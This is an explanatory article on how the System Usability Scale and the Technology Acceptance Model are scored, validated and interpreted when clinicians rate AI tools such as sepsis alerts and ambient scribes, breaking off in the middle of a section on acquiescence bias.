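# The System Usability Scale and the Technology Acceptance Model in evaluations of AI tools for clinicians

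## The two questionnaires and what they ask

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a ten-item questionnaire that scores how usable people find a system, from 0 to 100. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is a theory of why people come to use a technology, with its own questionnaire. Both date from the 1980s and were designed with office software in mind. Researchers now give both questionnaires to clinicians who have tried an AI tool or may soon receive one, and often take the answers as signs that clinicians trust the tool or will adopt it. How well the answers support those conclusions depends first on what the items cover.

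Risk alerts and ambient AI scribes will serve as examples. A risk alert is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or risk estimates. It uses data from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read and write patient records, to estimate a patient's chance of developing a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert interrupts a nurse or doctor when the estimate passes a threshold. An ambient AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. An alert can miss a sick patient or fire for a healthy one, and a scribe can omit a symptom or add a drug that nobody mentioned.

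### Usability, acceptance, adoption, trust and reliance

Evaluations of such tools often run together five things that can come apart.

Usability is how well a tool suits particular people doing a particular job in a particular setting. Brooke (1995), in *SUS: A Quick and Dirty Usability Scale*, argued that no tool is usable in the abstract, so specifying usability requires first saying who the users are, what they will do and where. The international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness (whether people complete their tasks, and how good the result is), efficiency (how much time and effort the tasks take) and satisfaction (how people feel about the system). An AI scribe that left allergies out of its notes would be ineffective even if the doctor liked using it.

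Acceptance is a looser term. In research on TAM it usually means favourable beliefs about a tool together with behavioural intention, a person's stated plan or willingness to use it, but some researchers use the term more broadly. Aldosari (2012), in *User acceptance of a picture archiving and communication system*, surveyed 89 staff of a hospital radiology department in Riyadh about the software that stored and distributed their medical images. The nine "acceptance" items covered how often respondents admired the system, complained about it, enjoyed working on it or bypassed it with film. Although the hospital had made the system mandatory and 84 of the 89 said that they always used it, their acceptance averaged 3.86 out of 5, so the scale evidently measured something other than use.

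Adoption is the use of a tool in practice over time, and system logs are the best measure of it. People can adopt a tool that they dislike. In *From safety to efficiency*, Larsson, Rydenfält and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 home care nurses in four Swedish municipalities during the COVID-19 pandemic and shadowed eight nurses through whole shifts. Two of the municipalities had replaced their fax machines with faxing through e-mail. Nurses there found the new method cumbersome and slow because they had to move documents between paper and screen, but they used it daily because the old machines were gone. The reverse happened with shared online lists of infected patients, which nurses had designed themselves and updated every day in 2021. By 2022 they had abandoned the lists, which had no purpose once restrictions ended. Ratings of each tool's ease of use would not have predicted either outcome.

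Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when a wrong output could do harm. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which can be right or wrong in a given case. A nurse may trust a sepsis alert in general but ignore tonight's because she has just seen the patient sitting up and eating. A doctor who thinks little of the same alert may order blood tests each time it fires because the hospital's protocol requires them. This reliance helps the patient when the alert is correct and leads to a needless blood draw when it is false. With an AI scribe, reliance mostly means signing the draft unchanged, which is efficient if the draft is accurate but dangerous if it contains a wrong dose. The doctor's opinion of the software when signing is the same in both cases.

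### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the SUS in the mid-1980s at Digital Equipment Corporation, where he ran a usability programme for an office software group in Reading, England. The group's main product, ALL-IN-1, offered e-mail, word processing and task management through menus on a text terminal. Customers visited a laboratory in groups of about six and took turns working through a set of tasks. Brooke recalls in *SUS: A Retrospective* that each session lasted 25 to 30 minutes, including briefing and debriefing. The staff gave no help during the tasks, so people often finished frustrated. Brooke expected that many would not complete a questionnaire of more than 25 questions, but ten boxes to tick were feasible. He released the scale to colleagues in 1986 with permission to pass it on. The chapter describing it was published in 1996 in a book on usability evaluation in industry,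 though the circulating copy is dated 1995.

In earlier research, Brooke had studied displays for finding faults in industrial plants and systems to support decisions by doctors. He had measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, and had treated their opinions of the system as a minor matter, because a wrong decision could have serious consequences. With office software, opinions mattered more because a product with a bad reputation among its users cost more to support and could lose sales. Brooke designed the SUS for that situation. It covers satisfaction and leaves effectiveness and efficiency to other measures. A sepsis alert has much more in common with the systems in his earlier research than with office software such as ALL-IN-1.

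The ten items came from a pool of 50 candidate statements. Brooke chose two pieces of software to test them on, a linguistic tool for ordinary users and a tool for systems programmers. By general agreement, one was very easy to use and the other almost impossible, even for people with strong technical skills. Twenty people from the office systems engineering group, from secretaries to systems programmers, rated both products against all 50 statements on a five-point scale of agreement. Brooke kept the statements that drew the most extreme answers. The correlations among the ten he kept ran from 0.7 to 0.9 in size, positive or negative, so people who agreed with one favourable statement tended to agree with the others. He alternated five statements favourable to the system with five unfavourable ones so that respondents would have to read each one before answering.

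This development process was modest by the standards of psychological testing. In the *System Usability Scale (SUS)* entry of the HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires, expert reviewers credited the original paper with three of thirteen recommended steps: defining its subject, matching the items to that definition and listing the final items. They did not find the full set of 50 candidate items, a reliability coefficient (a measure of how consistently the items vary together) or a test of validity. The selection method also limits what the scale can detect. Brooke kept statements because they separated easy-to-use software from hard-to-use software. Nobody tested whether they also separate software with correct output from software with wrong output, and there was little reason to do so for an office system in 1986.

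Respondents fill in the SUS after they have used the system and before anyone discusses it with them. They give their immediate reaction to each statement, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and tick the middle of the scale if they cannot answer. The scoring rule then turns all ten answers in the same direction. An odd-numbered item, which is favourable, contributes the answer minus 1. An even-numbered item, which is unfavourable, contributes 5 minus the answer. Each contribution therefore lies between 0 and 4, the ten together lie between 0 and 40, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 stretches the range to 100:

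SUS score = 2.5 × [sum over odd items of (answer − 1) + sum over even items of (5 − answer)]

Suppose a doctor uses an AI scribe for a morning clinic and then rates the ten SUS statements 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, 2. The table gives a short paraphrase of each statement.

| Item | Statement, condensed | Answer | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use the system frequently | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
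| 2 | Found it needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Thought it easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical support to use it | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Found its functions well integrated | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Found too much inconsistency in it | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Expects most people to learn it very quickly | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Found it very cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Felt very confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
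| 10 | Had to learn a lot before getting going | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

The contributions sum to 28, and 28 × 2.5 gives a score of 70. Changing any answer by one step would move the score by 2.5 points. A respondent who ticked the middle box for every item would score 50.

Whether a SUS score of 70 is good depends on how other systems score, and later researchers compiled norms for that comparison. The score is not a percentage of satisfaction or success. Brooke admits that the range of 0 to 100 was a marketing decision inside the company, because product managers and engineers could understand it at a glance, whereas a range of 10 to 50 would have needed explaining.

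Brooke also warns against reading single items, because he chose them only for how well they distinguish good systems from bad when taken together. Yet mixed opinions can be lost in the total, as his worked example shows. The imaginary respondent strongly agrees with wanting to use the system often and with feeling very confident, yet finds it complex, cumbersome and not easy to use. The item contributions add up to 22, which gives a score of 55. Someone who gave lukewarm answers throughout could also score 55.

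Two of the ten SUS items can still be mistaken for measures of intention and trust. Item 1, on wanting to use the system frequently, is close to a measure of intention, but it fits some tools badly. A doctor may value a sepsis alert because it seldom fires, and disagree with the statement for that reason. Item 9, on confidence, doesn't specify what the respondent is confident about. A doctor may feel sure of how to start the recording, find the draft and sign it, but doubt that the draft is accurate. Each item also contributes at most 10 of the 100 points, so a doctor's score would fall by only that much if their confidence went from full to none and their other answers stayed the same.

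### The Technology Acceptance Model

Fred Davis developed TAM in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (Davis, 1985), and brought it to a wide audience in two 1989 articles. Companies were committing large sums to systems that employees might not use, and Davis wanted to predict whether they would. Workplace trials took weeks and required a nearly finished product, so he proposed showing prototypes to prospective users in a short session, perhaps only on videotape, and measuring their motivation to use each one. He restricted the theory to systems that people choose to use, a condition that isn't met when a hospital makes a tool compulsory.

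The Technology Acceptance Model is based on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use is how far a person believes that using it would be free of effort. The final questionnaire has six items for each belief. Sauro's *Measuring Usefulness* lists all twelve, and the table condenses them.

| Perceived usefulness: the system would ... | Perceived ease of use: the person expects that ... |
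|---|---|
| let me finish tasks more quickly | learning to operate it would be easy |
| improve my job performance | getting it to do what I want would be easy |
| increase my productivity | interaction with it would be clear and understandable |
| make me more effective on the job | it would be flexible to interact with |
| make my job easier | becoming skilful with it would be easy |
| be useful in my job | it would be easy to use |

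As Sauro points out, the right-hand column overlaps heavily with the SUS. Both questionnaires have items on learning the system and on ease of use. The left-hand column has no counterpart in the SUS, so an AI scribe that was easy to use but saved no time could score well on the SUS and poorly on perceived usefulness. Neither column mentions errors in the output or harm to patients, so doctors who consider accuracy can reflect it only in their answers to general items on "performance" or "effectiveness".

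Davis took the structure of the theory from social psychology. In the theory of reasoned action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had developed, a person's behaviour follows from an intention, and the intention follows from two things. One is the person's attitude towards the behaviour. The other is the subjective norm, the person's sense of whether people who matter to them think they should do it. In symbols, with weights w₁ and w₂ that researchers estimate from data:

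intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm

The attitude comes from beliefs about consequences. Fishbein and Ajzen multiplied the strength of each belief by how good or bad the person considered that consequence, and added up the products. They advised researchers to interview people to find the relevant beliefs for each behaviour. Davis chose two beliefs in advance, based on earlier studies of computer users, and kept them separate in the calculation. This matters when a design change strengthens one belief and weakens the other. If an AI scribe made the doctor check every sentence against the recording, the notes might become more useful and the tool harder to use, and a single summed score could stay the same.

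The thesis version of TAM consists of four linear equations, here without their error terms:

ease of use = a weighted sum of the design features

usefulness = a weighted sum of the design features + b × ease of use

attitude = c × ease of use + d × usefulness

use = e × attitude

The equation for usefulness includes the term b × ease of use because a system that is easier to operate makes the time spent operating it more productive. If that time is a real share of someone's job, their overall performance improves. In the model, design features such as a better microphone or a clearer screen affect attitude and use only by changing one of the two beliefs, usefulness or ease of use.

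These equations leave out both subjective norm and intention, for reasons Davis gave that researchers can easily forget when they apply TAM elsewhere. People who see a prototype for the first time have had no chance to learn what their boss or colleagues think of it, so they could only guess at norms. Davis also thought that people need time to form an intention, because taking up a new system at work is a fairly important decision. Most people will not have decided minutes after a demonstration, so asking about intention that early produces an unstable answer.

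*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) added intention to TAM and compared the model with the theory of reasoned action. Researchers usually mean this version when they refer to TAM. It has the following paths, each illustrated with a doctor who is considering a scribe.

| Path | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Ease of use → usefulness | Starting a recording takes one tap, so the doctor expects to save more time |
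| Ease of use → attitude | The doctor likes the idea of using a tool that demands little effort |
| Usefulness → attitude | The doctor likes the idea of finishing notes before going home |
| Usefulness → intention | The doctor plans to use the scribe because it saves time, whether or not it is pleasant |
| Attitude → intention | The doctor plans to use the scribe because the prospect appeals |
| Intention → use | The doctor switches the scribe on in clinic |

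Davis and colleagues followed users for 14 weeks and found a correlation of 0.63 between intention and use at the end. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions, while ease of use had a small effect that faded over time. Attitude explained only part of the effect of these two beliefs on intention, so the model includes a direct path from usefulness to intention, and later versions dropped attitude. Subjective norms had no effect. A correlation of 0.63 is substantial for a questionnaire, but intention still accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in use (0.63 squared), and the setting had no patients.

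The companion article, *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), introduced the twelve items and tested them in two studies. Usefulness correlated with usage more strongly than ease of use did in both. Ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current usage in one study and 0.59 with future usage in the other, where the correlation for usefulness was 0.85. In the future-usage study, as *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* recounts, 40 participants tried two graphics programs in a laboratory and then predicted how likely they would be to use each one if their workplace had it. The 0.59 and 0.85 therefore relate one set of answers to another from the same people. Current usage was also self-reported, so neither study measured usage with system logs.

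### Expected use and experienced use

The original TAM items are worded for use before a first trial of a product, and the SUS items for use after one. The TAM items are conditional statements, for example that using the product "would improve my job performance". The respondent rates how likely each statement is on a seven-step scale from "extremely likely" on the left to "extremely unlikely" on the right. Most SUS items are in the past tense and concern a system the respondent has just used, although items 1, 4 and 7 are about future use. A doctor who fills in the original TAM questionnaire after a vendor's demonstration of a scribe is therefore predicting what it would be like to use, while a doctor who fills in the SUS after a morning with the scribe is mostly reporting on that experience.

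Davis saw that people find it harder to forecast a system's usefulness than its ease of use. After a short hands-on session, they have some direct experience of operating the system but must infer what it will do for their work. The gap is wide for clinical AI. A doctor can learn where an AI scribe's buttons are in ten minutes, but whether the scribe shortens the working day depends on how many errors the doctor will have to correct over weeks of real consultations, with accents, interruptions and patients who change the subject.

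Many researchers reword the items to suit people who already use a system, and keep the name TAM. *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* rewords them to rate experience, with answers on a scale of agreement instead of likelihood. It also converts each set of six answers to a range of 0 to 100 by taking the average, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100/6, so that an average answer of 5 on the seven-point scale becomes about 67. The result looks like a SUS score but is based on different questions. Aldosari's items for the imaging system also described experience, for instance that using it "has increased my productivity". A high usefulness score in that survey meant that staff believed they had benefited, more than three years after the hospital switched the system on, whereas a high score from doctors who have never seen a scribe means that they hope to benefit.

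Fishbein and Ajzen set out conditions under which a stated intention predicts behaviour, and Davis repeats them in his thesis. The question must match the behaviour in its target, action, context and time. For example, someone who wants to know whether people will buy a colour television within a year should ask about exactly that. By that rule, a question about willingness to use "AI in medicine" is a poor guide to whether a doctor will use a particular scribe in Tuesday's clinic. Attitudes towards an object, such as AI, predict specific acts less well than attitudes towards performing those acts. Prediction also weakens as time passes between question and behaviour, because people change their minds, and when the behaviour is not under their control. Clinicians often lack that control. A doctor cannot use a scribe that the hospital has not bought, and a nurse cannot easily avoid an alert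 that appears on every screen.

### TAM2, TAM3 and UTAUT

Later versions of the theory mostly put back influences that Davis had left out. TAM2, which Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis published in 2000, drops attitude and adds causes of perceived usefulness, both social (such as what colleagues and superiors expect) and work-related (such as the system's relevance to the job and the quality of its output). TAM3, which Venkatesh and Hillol Bala published in 2008, adds causes of perceived ease of use, such as confidence in one's own computer skills and anxiety about computers. (Davis's thesis used the labels TAM2 and TAM3 for two unrelated variants.) The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, merges TAM with seven other models. Its performance expectancy corresponds to perceived usefulness and its effort expectancy to perceived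 ease of use. It also includes social influence and facilitating conditions, meaning the organisational and technical support that a user can count on. For a scribe, facilitating conditions would include training, a working connection to the EHR and someone to call when the recording fails. In the original model, facilitating conditions act directly on use, while the other three factors shape intention. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary alter the strength of these effects.

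Williams, Rana and Dwivedi (2015), in *The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, report that UTAUT explained 69 per cent of the variation in intention to use a technology in the original six-month study of four organisations, compared with 17 to 53 per cent for the eight older models. These percentages describe intention, which respondents state on the same questionnaire as their beliefs, and do not apply to actual use. UTAUT's four factors do not include trust, so researchers who want to measure it have to add their own items, and two surveys of clinicians can both use UTAUT when only one includes a question about trust. Some researchers do add such items; trust appeared nine times as a keyword in the 174 UTAUT articles that Williams and colleagues reviewed.

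## How validation studies interpret the scores

Neither questionnaire has an item on errors in a system's output, but the scores could track errors indirectly, for instance if people found unreliable software cumbersome. Researchers test for such links in validation studies, which compare people's answers with one another and with outside evidence. Much of this work on the SUS comes from James Lewis, a researcher at IBM and later at the usability research company MeasuringU, and his colleague Jeff Sauro. In *The System Usability Scale*, Lewis (2018) reviews their results and other people's, and strongly recommends the scale.

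### Reliability of the SUS

Researchers usually report reliability, the consistency of a measurement, as coefficient alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the strength of the correlations among them. If the items vary by similar amounts, and the unfavourable ones have been reversed:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 5 / 5.5, or 0.91.

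Bangor, Kortum and Miller found the same alpha in 2008, when they analysed 2,324 SUS questionnaires from more than 200 studies. Other alpha estimates for the English version in Lewis's review range from 0.83 to 0.97, and translations average about 0.81. By a common rule, an alpha from 0.70 to 0.95 is acceptable. Correlations between items ran from 0.34 to 0.69 in the 2008 study. Brooke's were higher, at 0.7 to 0.9, probably because he compared a very easy product with a nearly impossible one, which pushed all ten answers in the same direction.

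A high alpha doesn't establish what the items measure, since ten statements about a screen's colour scheme could also reach 0.91. But it does suggest that no single item matters much to the total, and Lewis and Sauro confirmed this with 9,156 completed questionnaires from 112 industrial studies. They rescored the questionnaires ten times, leaving out a different item each time and multiplying the remaining contributions by 100/36 instead of 2.5. Every average stayed within one point of the full score. Researchers who evaluate a sepsis alert can therefore drop item 1, on wanting to use the system frequently, and still compare the score with those of other products. But average scores would also hardly change without item 9, on feeling confident, which is the SUS item closest to trust.

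Item 9 can still be informative when researchers report it separately. Brooke warned against reading single items, but he had data from only 20 people. Lewis and Sauro later used the averages from 166 studies to estimate what each item should score at a given SUS total. For item 9 the equation is:

expected average on item 9 = 0.70 + 0.0444 × SUS score

A product with a SUS score of 80 should average about 4.25 out of 5 on item 9, which measures confidence. If doctors gave an AI scribe a SUS score of 80 but averaged only 3.5 on item 9, they would find it easy to use but feel less confident than users of ordinary software do, a difference the total score would not show.

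### Validity and task success

Validity is the extent to which a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. One test is whether its scores correlate with other measures of the same thing. The table gives results from Lewis's review.

| Measure compared with the SUS | Correlation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| UMUX, a four-item usability questionnaire | 0.74 to 0.96 | 151 to 618 in each study |
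| CSUQ, a longer usability questionnaire | 0.76 | 618 |
| A single adjective for the product | 0.82 | almost 1,000 |
| Likelihood of recommending the product | 0.63 | 471 |
| Task success (Lewis, Brown and Mayes, 2015) | 0.50 | 471 |
| Task success (Lah and Lewis, 2016) | 0.50 | 18 |
| Task success (Peres, Pham and Phillips, 2013) | 0.22 | 85 |

SUS scores correlate well with other opinions of usability and much less well with whether people completed their tasks. SUS scores and task success shared about 5 per cent of their variation (the square of their correlation) in the study by Peres and colleagues and 25 per cent in the other two. The estimate from the study with 18 people is very imprecise, since its data are compatible with any correlation from about 0.04 to 0.78. Kortum and Peres reported in 2014 that people who completed their tasks gave higher scores, so the link is probably real.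 Lewis rates the scale's validity against objective usability as excellent, which seems generous because the correlation found by Peres and colleagues is below 0.30, which he cites as a common minimum for this kind of evidence.

A person can fail a task and still rate the system well because the SUS items concern how the work felt, and the person may not notice the failure. Unless someone checks the result, reaching a wrong answer smoothly feels the same as reaching the right one. People who do notice a failure may blame themselves rather than the system. A single SUS score also covers a whole session, so two easy tasks can outweigh a third that went wrong. A person can also get the right result but rate the system lower because it was a struggle.

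Users of office software often notice when it fails, for example because an e-mail doesn't send, but a doctor using an AI scribe can miss the failures that matter most. A doctor who unknowingly signs a note that omits an allergy believes the task is complete, and can honestly report that the scribe was easy to use and that they felt confident using it. The correlation between SUS scores and success could easily be lower for such tools than in the studies above.

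### Where the figure of 68 comes from

A SUS score is easier to interpret when it can be compared with norms, the usual scores across many earlier studies. Bangor, Kortum and Miller reported an average of about 70 in 2008. Only 6 per cent of the studies they collected averaged below 50, and none averaged below 30. Sauro then combined their data with other collections and found an average of 68 across 446 studies and more than 5,000 individual responses. A later set of 166 studies averaged 70.8.

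A score of 68 therefore marks the middle of a distribution. MeasuringU places it at the 50th percentile, so about half of all tested products fall below it, however good or bad products are overall. Nobody derived it from the level of usability that people need to work safely or well. Evaluations of clinical tools often use 68 as a threshold, but it does not separate a failing score of 67 from a passing score of 69.

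The average also depends on which products companies chose to test. Public websites made up 174 of the 446 studies and averaged 67.0. Business-to-business software averaged 67.6 (30 studies), consumer software averaged 74.0 (19 studies), and internal workplace software averaged 76.7 (21 studies). An AI scribe that scored 72 would be above the average for all products but below the average for internal workplace software, which is arguably the closer match.

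### Adjectives and grades

Several researchers have matched SUS scores to words or letters. Bangor, Kortum and Miller added an eleventh question to almost 1,000 questionnaires, asking respondents to choose one of seven labels for the product, from "worst imaginable" to "best imaginable". The average SUS score was 35.7 among people who chose "poor", 50.9 for "OK", 71.4 for "good" and 85.5 for "excellent". These averages do not mark where one category ends and the next begins.

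The same group also proposed school grades with fixed limits, from A for 90 and above down to F for below 60. Their acceptability bands label scores below 50 "not acceptable", scores from 50 to 70 "marginal" and higher scores "acceptable". Sauro and Lewis instead graded on a curve, so a product's grade depends on how many earlier studies it outscores. On their scale, the top 15 per cent of studies (78.9 and above) earn some form of A, scores from 65.0 to 71.0 earn a C, and scores of 51.6 or lower earn an F. The table applies all four schemes to the same five scores, giving each score the adjective whose average score is nearest.

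| SUS score | Fixed grade | Curved grade | Nearest adjective | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | F | F | OK | Not acceptable |
| 57 | F | D | OK | Marginal |
| 68 | D | C | Good | Marginal |
| 78 | C | B+ | Good | Acceptable |
| 85 | B | A+ | Excellent | Acceptable |

A developer could truthfully report a score of 68 as "good", and a critic could report the same score as a D. Some project teams took "OK" to mean that a product needed no improvement, so Kortum now uses "fair" instead. The adjectives also vary between publications. MeasuringU's summary table labels scores from 25.1 to 51.6 "poor", a range that includes the 50.9 given by people who said "OK".

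The choice of label can change how readers interpret an evaluation of clinical AI. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* reports a median SUS score of 82 from doctors who tried an AI tool for managing infections. That is an A on the curved scale and a B on the fixed one. Using their own categories, the researchers classified 5 of the 16 doctors' scores as "excellent", 9 as "good" and 2 as "poor". All of these labels describe the same answers, so readers need both the number and the name of the scale.

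### Comparisons for clinical AI

The EHR is the obvious benchmark, since doctors spend hours a day in it and many AI tools run inside it. *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout* (Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues, 2019) reports a national survey of US physicians conducted between October 2017 and March 2018. Of the 30,456 physicians invited, 5,197 completed the main questionnaire. A random 1,250 of these also received the SUS, with "my EHR" in place of "the system", and 870 answered all ten items. Their average score was 45.9, in the bottom 9 per cent of scores from earlier studies of other technologies, and 733 of the 870 rated their EHR below 68.

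Only 17 per cent of the invited physicians took part in the main survey, which could have favoured people with complaints. Melnick and colleagues followed up a sample of those who had not responded and found that they were similar in age and rate of burnout, so response bias alone is unlikely to explain the low score. The meaning of the score is less certain, because much of the data behind the norms comes from people who had just tried a few tasks, whereas the physicians were rating software that they had to use every day, along with the paperwork that came with it. Each additional SUS point was associated with 3 per cent lower odds of burnout, but SUS scores explained only 5.8 per cent of the variation in burnout scores. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether poor software contributes to burnout or whether physicians with burnout rate software more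 harshly.

Melnick and colleagues compared the EHR with everyday products that other researchers had measured, from Google search at 93 down to Microsoft Excel at 57. They gave Excel an F, although 57 is a D on the curved scale. Excel's low score suggests a limit to such comparisons, because a spreadsheet program does far more than a search box and designers cannot make it as simple, and an EHR is even more complex. Melnick agreed that an EHR's score probably has a ceiling, according to Psychiatric News' *Physicians Give EHRs Failing Grade on Usability*.

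No later national survey of US physicians appears to have repeated the SUS. *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* gives an average of 46.1 from 848 physicians, but they were respondents to the same survey, so the figure is not independent confirmation. Holmgren, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians*, surveyed 2,067 doctors about separate EHR functions and found that alerts had the lowest usability. KLAS, a health technology research company, reported in 2026 on more than 121,000 clinicians at 92 organisations, which it sorts into six levels of EHR experience. Neither set of results can be converted into a SUS score. The benchmark of 45.9 is now almost nine years old, and EHR software has changed since.

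General AI chat products provide a much higher benchmark. In *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, Lewis and Sauro (2025) describe an early 2025 survey in which 153 people in the United States rated the chat product they used. Gemini scored 81.5, an A on the curved scale, while Claude received a B+ and ChatGPT a B. With about 50 people per product, the differences were not statistically significant. MeasuringU surveyed 420 US users in May 2026 and added Grok. In *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat*, Scott (2026) reports that all four products scored above 68 and that only 3.1 points separated the highest from the lowest.

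These surveys also provide some evidence on whether SUS scores track errors. In 2025, inaccurate answers were among the main complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini. In 2026, accuracy was the top complaint about ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but Claude's users mostly objected to usage limits and misread prompts. The products also differed more in users' willingness to recommend them than in SUS scores. The Net Promoter Score, which subtracts the percentage of unenthusiastic users from the percentage of very enthusiastic ones, was 28 for Claude and 7 for ChatGPT. Survey complaints are a crude measure of error, but people evidently can find a chat product easy to use while doubting its answers.

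Suppose doctors give an AI scribe a SUS score of 78. That score is higher than those of roughly four-fifths of earlier products and 32 points above the EHR's, but about level with that of ordinary chat software. The comparison with the EHR favors the scribe because the EHR does hundreds of jobs and the scribe does only one. Chat software is a fairer comparison in terms of complexity, but the people who rated it were members of the public who had chosen it themselves and had no patients to protect. A score for a sepsis alert is even harder to interpret because the alert may be a single message, so a nurse who rates it could be rating the surrounding EHR.

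A more informative comparison is with how the same clinicians do the job now, such as by typing their own notes or using a rival scribe. Lewis recommends combining norms with direct comparisons between competing products. Such comparisons also work with few people. In a 2004 experiment by Tullis and Stetson, employees of a financial company rated two websites, one of which was clearly better. Random samples of 12 SUS respondents were enough to identify the better site every time, and samples of 8 were enough three times in four. Estimating a single product's score precisely takes many more people. If 20 doctors' ratings varied as much as those in the EHR survey, the margin of error would be about ±10 points, and an average of 70 would be compatible with anything from a D to an A−.

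Lewis cautions that people who rate two products side by side may exaggerate the difference. Experience also affects SUS scores, so a doctor's ratings of a system used for ten years and one used for a week are not directly comparable. Published scores may come from the seller's own tests, because US certification rules require EHR vendors to conduct usability tests and publish the results, including satisfaction. *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) uses the SUS scores from those reports to compare 2014 with 2015. A hospital that consults such scores should check who took part and which tasks they did.

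### Davis's validation of the TAM questionnaire

Davis tested his questionnaire more thoroughly than Brooke tested the SUS. He began with 14 statements for each belief, some favourable and some unfavourable, and found that the answers grouped partly by tone instead of by belief. The final version has six statements for each belief, all favourable. Lewis's *Perceived Usability* reports an alpha of 0.98 for perceived usefulness and 0.94 for perceived ease of use in Davis's laboratory study of two graphics programs.

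Davis also used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together. The usefulness items formed one group and the ease items another, so respondents treated the two beliefs as different. The alpha of 0.98 is above the usual upper limit of 0.95, and values that high tend to mean that items repeat each other. For example, someone who agrees that a program would "increase my productivity" will nearly always agree that it would make them more effective on the job.

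In that study, usefulness had a correlation of 0.85 with self-predicted use and ease of use had one of 0.59, which correspond to 72 and 35 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Both correlations may have been raised because someone who had just rated a program as very useful would have found it odd to predict that they would not use it. The result supports the claim that usefulness matters more than ease of use to whether people expect to use a program, but it cannot establish how many of them would have used either program.

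The 14-week study by Davis and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much more weakly usefulness ratings correlate with actual use than with predicted use. Intention and use had a correlation of 0.63 when both were measured at the end of the period, but intention after a one-hour introduction had a correlation of only 0.35 with use 14 weeks later. If usefulness affects use only through intention, as TAM assumes, early ratings of usefulness should have a correlation of about 0.85 × 0.35, or 0.30, with later use. That corresponds to 9 per cent of the variation in use instead of 72 per cent. The estimate is only indicative because the two correlations come from different people and different software. Field studies that compare TAM answers with system logs are a better guide.

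### How far the SUS overlaps with TAM

In 2020, Lah, Lewis and Šumak tested how much the two questionnaires have in common. They gave people the SUS and a version of the TAM questionnaire reworded to rate experience, in three surveys about PowerPoint, Gmail and the e-mail program IBM Notes. The Gmail survey was in Slovenian. Lewis reports the correlations.

| Product | Respondents | SUS and ease of use | SUS and usefulness |
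|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 483 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Gmail | 397 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| IBM Notes | 546 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The SUS and TAM's ease-of-use scale measure nearly the same thing. Lah and colleagues used answers to both questionnaires to predict how likely people were to recommend each product. In the PowerPoint survey, usefulness and ease of use together explained 65 per cent of the variation in those ratings, and replacing ease of use with the SUS raised the figure to 67 per cent. The results for Gmail and Notes were equally close. Researchers who give clinicians both the SUS and the six ease-of-use items therefore collect mostly redundant information.

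Usefulness and the SUS overlap only partly, sharing 37 per cent of their variation for PowerPoint and 27 per cent for Gmail. When both were included in the prediction for PowerPoint, they had about equal weight (0.44 for usefulness and 0.48 for the SUS), so usefulness added information that the SUS did not. The 2025 survey of AI chat products included one question on usefulness and one on ease of use, and users of all three products rated ease of use higher. An evaluation of an AI scribe that reports only the SUS could miss a similar gap.

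IBM Notes is the exception, with 69 per cent of variation in common. Part of the reason may be that the researchers removed people whose answers disagreed, which raises the correlation. *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* describes what appears to be the same survey, with 546 IBM employees, and reports removing 22 other people whose scores on the questionnaires differed by more than 50 points, on the assumption that they had misread the scales. Lewis suggests that the difference may also arise because people had more choice about using some of the three products than others. If having little choice makes ratings of ease and usefulness more closely correlated, clinicians' ratings of a compulsory tool will be a poor guide to which of the two is the problem.

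## How question wording and format bias the answers

The wording and layout of a questionnaire can change people's answers, which validation studies treat as their opinions of a system. One possible effect is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The SUS alternates favourable and unfavourable statements to guard against this. The twelve TAM items are all favourable, so someone who agreed with all of them would appear to find any system useful and easy to use.

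### Acquiescence and mixed wording

Suppose a nurse ticks 4 for every SUS statement without reading them. The five favourable statements contribute 3 each and the five unfavourable ones contribute 1 each, which gives 20 × 2.5 = 50. If all ten statements were favourable, each would contribute 3 and the score would be 75. The nurse's opinion is unknown in both cases, but mixing the statements keeps these careless answers from producing a favourable score.

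Mixed wording also cancels weaker acquiescence. If the tendency raises every answer by d steps, and no answer reaches the end of its scale, the scores change as follows:

standard SUS: 2.5 × (5d − 5d) = 0

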